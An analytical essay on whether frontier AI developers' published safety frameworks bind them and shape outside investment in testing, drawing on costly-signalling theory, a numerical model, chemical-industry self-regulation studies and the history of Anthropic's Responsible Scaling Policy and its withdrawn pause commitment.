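# Whether published safety frameworks bind AI developers and shape investment by others

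## What safety frameworks promise and how a promise could bind

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire and sets out what it will do when they appear. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They deal mainly with severe harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI research that outpaces human oversight. The first frameworks were entirely voluntary. The developer wrote the text, judged its own compliance and could change the terms.

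People disagree about what such a policy is worth. A company that can rewrite its promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep may not have promised much. But publication puts the text in front of employees, customers, journalists and regulators, and some of them can make it harder for the company to drop. Publication may also affect what others invest in. A testing organisation has more reason to build an expensive test of whether a model can help make bioweapons if a developer has said publicly that it will act on the result.

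### The parts of a framework

A complete framework has a capability threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard, a decision-maker and a revision rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects excerpts from every published framework METR could find, which makes these parts easier to see.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers a duty. OpenAI sets its "High" level for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Its "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, but for one that reaches Critical it must have them during development, whether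 or not it plans a release.

Developers use evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold, which is difficult. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the early idea of these policies, described the options in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. A laboratory could run a version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but it would be slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would show where novices have trouble and what kind of advice helps them. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, often just sets of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails easy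 questions probably cannot help someone make a weapon, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, so developers are supposed to leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest the threshold is near.

Safeguards come in two main forms. Some limit what users can get out of a released model by training it to refuse, monitoring requests, or restricting access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training.

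Somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat, and several frameworks give the board a role. Finally, the revision rule sets out how the developer may change any of this.

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks in force in December 2025 contained each element:

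| Part | Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Described levels of dangerous capability | 9 |
| Evaluation | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Evaluation | Effort to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |
| Safeguard | Limits on the deployed model | 12 |
| Safeguard | Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Safeguard | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Safeguard | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
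| Decision-maker | Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Revision rule | Policy on updates | 12 |

The elements that all twelve companies included, such as a way to update the policy, are the ones that leave them the most discretion. Four companies (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) gave no conditions for halting development. The least common element is a commitment to test hard enough that the results do not understate what the model can do. Without that commitment, test results can easily stay below a threshold.

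### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a version marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. Four more joined later. By the end of 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks, from companies including Microsoft, the Korean internet firm Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Lawmakers had also begun to build on the idea, most directly in California, where a 2025 statute requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

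The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in the policy archive AGORA) is the nearest thing to a common standard that the companies wrote for themselves. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, to explain how they chose them and to give specific examples. They also agreed to take input from trusted parties, including their home governments as appropriate. They would monitor how close a model was to a threshold and continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to a note in the text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold.

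The same document allows companies to change their frameworks. Because the science was young, their approaches "may evolve in the future", and each company would publish any update with its reasons. Read strictly, the Seoul commitments obliged companies to have a policy and to be open about changing it, but not to keep any particular threshold, so a signatory that weakens its framework and explains why has kept its word. The commitments also let a company withhold details where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share more with trusted parties such as its home government.

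### Promises in if-then form

Karnofsky calls the core of a framework an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs more time to get them ready. In his example about weapons of mass destruction, the tripwire is a model whose coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

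Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause further development when the warning signs appear, before a model reaches the tripwire.

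The form has a clear political advantage: two people who disagree completely about when dangerous AI will arrive can sign the same commitment, because the one who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than some testing. It also helps people plan. Evaluators know which question their tests should answer, and security teams can count back from the date when they expect a model to reach the threshold. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time for the next level. Anthropic is describing its own conduct, but it had at least already started spending money on hiring.

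He writes that, over the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks success will depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. He also accepts that early commitments can carry an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building something more capable. Without this clause, a careful developer that stops alone may just hand the lead to a careless one. But the clause is most likely to apply when competition is strongest, which is also when a developer has the most to lose by keeping its promise.

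### Why a public promise might be costly to break

Political scientists have terms for this problem because governments often face it. A threat or a promise is easy to make, so others believe it only if the speaker would lose something by going back on it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) and sorted costly signals into four types.

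A government or company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that will embarrass or hurt it later if it backs down. Sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities, are incurred at the start. Installment costs, such as continuing verification, come later. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover some of them, depending on how it behaves afterwards; the CSET researchers give investment in more interpretable models as an example. Quek (2021) introduced installment and reducible costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs could do so when the cost was low.

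Publishing a safety framework is mostly a way for a developer to bind itself. The document takes little effort to write, and any force it has depends on other people noticing if the developer backs out and doing something about it. Outsiders can easily check a promise to run a test before release if the company publishes the results with the model, but it is much harder for them to check a promise about how the company handles a model it uses only internally, so the same wording binds the company less there.

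The other types matter because they change what it costs to comply. Once a developer has built a testing laboratory, its next round of tests will be faster and cheaper. The money already spent gives it no reason to keep its promise, because that money is gone either way. A long contract with outside auditors works a bit differently, since the developer has to keep paying and the auditors continue their checks. A framework backed by both a laboratory and an audit contract is more believable than the same text alone.

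These ideas need care when applied to companies because they were developed to describe states, and the CSET researchers warn that commercial firms may see the costs differently. A government that bluffs about a red line risks a war, whereas a company that drops a safety promise may lose some recruits and get brief bad publicity while its sales continue to grow.

### Departing from the text and revising it

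A developer can get out of a promise by acting against the text while it is in force (a departure) or by first changing the text to allow the same conduct (a revision). For example, OpenAI would depart from its 2025 framework if it released a model at the High level with no safeguards, but it would be revising the framework if it first raised the threshold for High so that the model no longer met it.

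A developer that departs from its framework is easier to criticize than one that revises it, because opponents can point to the rule and to what the company did. A revision leads to an argument about whether the new rule is better, and the developer can usually offer some defense, because early thresholds were crude and some needed changing. Critics sometimes treat departures and revisions as equivalent, and for people exposed to the risk they may well be. The difference for the developer narrows when a revision comes close to a launch. A company that rewrites a threshold a year before any model gets near it appears to be learning, but one that does so in the week of a launch will struggle to convince anyone that this is its reason.

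A text that its author can change at will may still constrain that author, provided the changes are visible and someone cares about them. A good revision record helps make them visible. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is Anthropic's archive of goals that it has completed or meaningfully changed. The entry for one goal, on finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, gives the wording as of February 2026, the target date of January 2027, the date of completion and the date when Anthropic took the goal off its current list. An outsider can use such a record to compare old and new versions in a few minutes, whereas a developer that keeps no record can change its text quietly with almost no consequences.

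Staff are probably the most important audience, since a frontier developer depends on a few people whom every rival wants to hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) about candidates who joined because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but finds the evidence flawed, because candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit may name the practice whether or not it affected their decision. Amodei is also describing why rivals adopt a practice. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the same people would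 leave or refuse to join a company that dropped it.

Business customers have a more practical interest in a developer's safeguards. A bank that has built a product around a model and described the safeguards to its own risk committee has to redo work if they change. The bank may ask the developer to write the safeguards into its contract. If the developer agrees, it can no longer change them without the bank's consent.

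A published framework gives the press and campaigners a standard to judge a developer by. In February 2026, Anthropic openly revised its framework to withdraw its promise to pause. Months later, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin still listed the change among reasons to doubt the company, and Amodei answered him directly and at length, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The revision evidently did Anthropic some harm, but not enough to deter the company from making it.

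Courts are the least certain of these audiences, because it is unsettled how far a judge would hold a developer to a purely voluntary text. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices can face a legal claim even if no law required the practices, and changing the text later does not change what people had already relied on. This legal risk grows when a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But if a framework is full of phrases like "as appropriate", a claimant has little to base a case on, and a warning that the policy may change gives the company a defence.

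### A worked example

A small model, using only invented numbers, shows how the effects on the developer and on outsiders can reinforce each other.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until outside testers have checked its safeguards. Keeping the promise delays the release and costs it profit of D. Breaking the promise costs it R in reputation, counting lost staff, customers and goodwill. There is also a probability p of a fine of size F. The developer keeps its promise if

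D ≤ R + pF

If R is $200 million, p is 0.5 and F is $1 million, the right-hand side is $200.5 million. Only $500,000 of that is the expected fine, and the rest is reputation.

The length of the delay depends on whether testers have already built the tests. If they haven't, the developer has to wait while they do, and the delay costs $300 million. That is more than the $200.5 million the developer would lose by departing from its framework, so it departs. If the tests are ready, the delay costs $100 million and the developer complies. A fine could close the gap in the first case, but at the same probability it would have to be $200 million, two hundred times larger.

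An evaluator might have to pay $2 million to build tests that are worth $5 million to it if the developer uses them and nothing otherwise. If q is the probability that the developer uses them, the evaluator's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is 5q − 2, so it invests only if q is above 0.4. Even with an honest developer, q is below 1 because the model may never reach the threshold.

Assume also that there are several evaluators, each covering a different danger, and that the delay gets shorter only when most of them are ready. This matters. A single evaluator that could shorten the delay alone would simply build its tests and count on the developer to comply. With several, anyone who invests while the others hold back is likely to lose the $2 million. That leaves two stable outcomes:

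| What evaluators expect | What they do | Cost of delay | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests will probably be used (q above 0.4) | Invest | $100m | Complies |
| Tests will probably not be used (q below 0.4) | Hold back | $300m | Departs |

In both rows, outsiders' expectation turns out to be right, and nobody would gain by being the only one to act differently. The developer has the same reputation at stake and faces the same fine in both, so whether it keeps its promise depends on whether outsiders expected it to and prepared.

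Suppose the evaluators start out at q = 0.6. Each expects to gain $1 million, so they invest. The developer then revises its framework to say that it still values outside testing but will decide case by case whether to use it. The evaluators lower their estimate to 0.3, which turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $500,000, and they stop building tests. Existing tests still work for a while, so the current model may be released with its checks done, and the effect of the revision may go largely unnoticed. But no tests are ready for the next model. Waiting for them would cost $300 million, and the developer departs from a promise it would have kept at a cost of $100 million. The developer need not have planned this outcome. If the revision had lowered q from 0.9 to 0.6, the evaluators would have kept investing, because both figures are above their break-even point of 0.4.

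In the model, outside investment can change the developer's decision only if R is between $99.5 million and $299.5 million. Within that range, the outcome depends on evaluators' expectations. Below it, the developer would depart even with every test ready, and above it, the developer would comply even with none.

The calculation so far counts only the cost of departing from the promise, but the developer could revise it instead. If revising the promise in advance costs $80 million in reputation and carries no risk of a fine, the developer would rather revise than accept even the short delay, which costs $100 million. The good outcome then no longer holds, even though a departure would still cost the developer more than $200 million. A sensible evaluator therefore considers whichever option costs the developer less, departing from the promise or revising it.

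A developer facing a $300 million delay should often pay for the tests itself, at $2 million a set. But a good test takes months to build, and more money cannot always speed that up. A tester on the developer's payroll is also in a weaker position to fail the model.

### The objection from the chemical industry

The model assumes that breaking a promise seriously harms the developer. Many economists would dispute that, and a well-studied case supports them. They argue that a pledge without penalties attracts poor performers, who have the most to gain from looking responsible and have less reason to improve once they have joined.

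*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested this on Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of the US chemical industry set up in 1989. The industry needed it because a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s. Members had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no emissions levels. Each company graded its own progress and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider checked the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

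King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which US factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, with 130 firms in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what each facility should emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare how well firms ran their plants, regardless of what the firms made.

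Larger and better-known firms, which had reputations to protect, were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were firms that polluted more than their peers. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. People often overstate this finding. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, though they are more confident that it did no good. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress that they would probably have made without the programme.

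Later work on the same programme is more mixed than the objection suggests. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent. A second statistical method also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 2.99 under the first method.

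One plausible explanation is that an accident hurts the company that has it, through damaged plant, lawsuits and bad press, while slightly high routine emissions mostly hurt people elsewhere. If so, a voluntary code works best where it helps firms do what is already in their interest. Promises to protect model weights would then deserve more trust than promises to delay a profitable release, because AI developers already want to keep their weights from being stolen.

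The usual remedy is outside checking, but evidence from the chemical industry gives reason to doubt that it is enough. From 2005 the industry's association required every member to get independent certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, not that it polluted less. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer followed its own procedure may add just as little if the procedure allows a dangerous release.

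Defenders of safety frameworks can reply that conditions differ, and King and Lenox offer some support. They contrast Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear power, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. Nuclear operators were few, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. The inspectors twice gave that regulator their assessment of an operator, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, takes a similar view of what works: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can adjust the rules.

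Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in one of these respects, because it has only a handful of leading developers. Each publishes a framework under its own name, so a poor performer is easier to spot than one chemical company among 160. Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, which nobody could do with a chemical plant. But frontier AI and nuclear power differ completely in how much their firms compete, and for most of the period since 2023 no regulator could act when a developer broke its framework.

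The list of Seoul signatories gives a rough check on whether companies could sign without following through. Of the sixteen that signed in May 2024, ten have frameworks among the twelve that METR counted in December 2025. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, had none on the list ten months after the deadline they had accepted. Some of them may have thought they were not building frontier models, and METR may have applied a stricter standard than they would. Still, a shortfall of more than a third is about what one would expect from a collective pledge if the economists' objection is right. The objection is weaker against the companies that did publish, since critics can compare their conduct with what they wrote.

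### When an outside investment is a matching one

If frameworks draw in outside investment, it should be possible to find examples. These are hard to identify because spending on AI testing has many causes: models became more capable, incidents frightened people, governments set up institutes, and companies found a market. An investment counts as matching only if the developer's promise to act at a threshold made it worth more to the party that paid. Four tests help separate matching investments from other spending.

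The simplest condition is that the outsider decided to spend after the developer published the commitment, or at least after it was clearly coming. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote guidelines on the security needed to keep model weights from different kinds of attacker. Karnofsky notes that by 2024 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on these guidelines in their frameworks. RAND's work shaped the frameworks, so it doesn't meet this condition. A security firm that later built a product to help developers reach RAND's security levels would be a better example of spending that a framework influenced.

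The work also has to fit the framework's own thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. A test that measures exactly this is useful mainly to someone applying OpenAI's policy or one like it. A general biology quiz would be useful to many people even if no framework existed, so funding for one is weak evidence that a framework prompted the investment.

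An investor's statements at the time are useful evidence of why it invested, especially in a grant application, budget request or contract, where the reason had to persuade someone with money. Praise for the developer in a later press release is much weaker evidence, because organisations that depend on a developer for access to its models have a strong incentive to praise its policy. Some investors will have had the framework in mind without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention should not rule a case out.

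The hardest thing to establish is how much others would have invested without the frameworks. One approach is to compare spending on dangers that frameworks cover with spending on dangers they leave out. Nearly all twelve frameworks cover cyberattacks, while only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion until it dropped the category in its 2025 revision. If outside spending on persuasion tests continued as before, OpenAI's threshold probably hadn't attracted it. The comparison is imprecise, because a sharp rise in models' hacking ability would attract money to cyber tests with or without a framework. Better evidence would be a case where an evaluator cancelled a planned test because a developer had weakened the threshold it was for.

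## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest safety framework, and the company has logged its changes in unusual detail. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. For people outside the company, the most important promise in the early versions was that Anthropic would stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept that promise while it was fairly easy to keep, then withdrew it in February 2026, before keeping it became much harder.

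### The promise and its first revisions

Anthropic built the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. ASL-3, for example, applies to models that could significantly help someone who has basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up with scaling. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the sentence when Anthropic withdrew the promise. The pause was implicit because it followed from a rule that Anthropic could not proceed to the next model without safeguards in place. Anthropic was more direct on the first page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where it called the policy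 "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's pause commitment was weakest at the highest safety levels. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. The most important if-then commitments therefore did not specify what Anthropic had to do, and nobody could work out how long a pause at ASL-4 would last or what would end it.

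Some early revisions to the policy followed lapses the company reported itself. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed the tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy to match. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain could not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal each time, though that judgment is harder to check for the weak tests than for the three-day delay.

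These were small departures, and the company dealt with them partly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0 (October 2024) doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had a reasonable case for both changes. The three-month schedule had pushed teams into running tests when they should have been improving them, and nobody could yet predict a margin with confidence. In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic gave up a more important duty, to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below. That duty would have forced it to say more about the upper levels in time.

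### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the best evidence that the policy changed its conduct. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. These separate models screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material on chemical and biological weapons.

The classifiers were one layer of a larger system. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included vetting for trusted users who need looser limits, slower monitoring to detect misuse after the event, and a rapid response to new ways of bypassing the safeguards. To protect the model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Many of the security measures were already in place when it published the plans, so not all of them can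 be attributed to the policy.

Anthropic says it applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether its models required them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had come out by the time the trial ended. A developer that wanted to escape its commitment could easily have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

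Anthropic writes only that it met the standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gives no figure for money spent, legitimate requests blocked by the classifiers or any delay to a release. It is also hard to say how much Anthropic would have built without the policy. OpenAI later deployed similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign that rivals followed its example, but both companies may have been responding to the same growth in their models' abilities. Still, the policy made the safeguards a condition of launch, which gave the teams building them a claim on the company's time and money that they might not otherwise have had.

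Shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve, in what it called a minor revision to a footnote. The old text excluded only one kind of insider from the standard, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the safeguards no longer had to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

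Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the change log in which the company gave its reasons. Anthropic thought that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a general method of defeating the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. But someone who posted stolen weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument holds only if theft is much less likely. The log does not record whether Anthropic could have met the standard as originally worded. Because the change came so close to the activation, it looks as though Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit what it had managed to build, even if the adjustment was defensible.

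### What version 3.0 took away

Anthropic published a rewritten version of its scaling policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends a similar standard for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it alone.

The policy states Anthropic's recommendation for the industry alongside the company's own plan, which makes the gap between them visible. For a model that could help expert teams create weapons far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying paths to such a weapon and brief policymakers on them. The policy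 also no longer lists the controls that future levels would require. Instead, it says a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

Anthropic dropped nearly all of its pause commitment but kept a duty to delay in two situations, which several news reports missed when they described the pause as gone. Both situations depend on its rivals and involve a "highly capable" model, which the February text defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The first three rows below summarise Anthropic's commitments, and the fourth follows from them.

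| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
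| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No specific safeguard | No |

The last row is roughly the situation that people worry about most, and Anthropic has promised no delay in that case. The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap, because it concerns research ability. A model that could help create a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research to that extent would trigger neither duty to delay, however large Anthropic's lead.

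Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it has only partial knowledge of its rivals' unreleased models. It concedes that it often won't know which situation applies.

### What Anthropic added

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says these are public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments, but it promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

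Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model at its release, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. It also includes an overall judgment on whether the benefits justify the danger. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals are imposing similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that elects some of the directors. This requirement is a real check on the argument most likely to be used to excuse a dangerous release, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

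The new policy also provides for external review. Reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly unredacted report and publish their criticism. But Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge it. No model met the first condition in February, though the company said it was already running pilot reviews.

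An outside group deciding whether to hire staff for such reviews would have had trouble estimating when they would be needed. Anthropic noted that no well-established organisations did this kind of work. In April it gave the Trust the power to request a review at any time, which should have raised expected demand a little. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should do so for the next one.

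### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the following months. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought best, even if no rule required it. Version 3.4, effective July 8, limited the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all regular staff could read them. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. The change slightly weakens one safeguard, since employees who see the whole report are best placed to notice if the public version misleads.

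Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since version 3.3 in May, the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and spread a weapon without recruiting one. A model that gave an expert team a lot of help without replacing the specialist could meet the February threshold but not the later one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The new wording is more precise, but the threshold also looks harder to reach. The old wording was still on the public Roadmap in October.

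Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice. In the July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down do not count. Changing the threshold changes when the remaining duty to delay and the requirement for external review apply. In the October edition of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly reach this level as soon as early 2027.

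### The reasons for giving it up

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen and says it wanted to prepare for it.

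Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because the previous policy already had an exception for it, as OpenAI's framework does. The clause, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause did not allow Anthropic to go ahead without the safeguards if it reached a threshold first. Version 3.0 makes that possible whenever Anthropic's lead is small.

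Anthropic's other reasons help explain why it wanted this flexibility. It had found that its thresholds were ambiguous and that regulation had little political support in Washington. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards it had sketched for higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

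Holden Karnofsky, whose early work on if-then commitments had helped make the case for such policies, had joined Anthropic by then and argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky had concluded that specific commitments were the wrong strategy and that ambitious goals would work better. Karnofsky also presented the new version as a natural development of a document Anthropic had always said it would revise.

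Anthropic published its own verdict on what the policy had achieved:

| What Anthropic hoped for | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pressure inside the company to build safeguards | Worked, with ASL-3 as the main example |
| Other developers adopting similar policies | Worked, and the idea reached law in California, New York and the EU |
| Agreement about risk when models crossed thresholds | Mostly failed, because nobody could say for certain when they had |
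| Governments acting together at higher levels | Had moved slowly, with little progress at the federal level in the US |

The claim about other developers is fair but a little generous. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. Both companies were also under pressure from governments and researchers. The failures are more relevant to the pause. Anthropic had expected to hold back alone only until clear evidence of danger persuaded others to join. The evidence never became clear enough, so the company was left with a promise that it might have to keep by itself.

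### Broken promise or permitted revision

Mowshowitz accepts much of this reasoning but still thinks Anthropic broke its word. He thinks people had relied on the earlier commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder to trust the company or to build agreements between developers and governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise merely because it had made it, but he argues that a correct decision to break a promise can still carry a penalty, since promises would otherwise be worthless whenever they became inconvenient.

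He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and takes a harsher view of the original policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He supports both dropping it and holding the company to account for having made the promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It favours honesty about a company's limits over commitments the company will not follow in practice, but adds that the result depends on how Anthropic uses its new freedom and how other developers react.

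If the test is whether Anthropic violated a policy while it was in force, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaking it. It followed its own procedure and published the new policy before reaching the levels at which the old one would have been hardest to keep. Anyone who had read the whole of the old policy knew that it could change.

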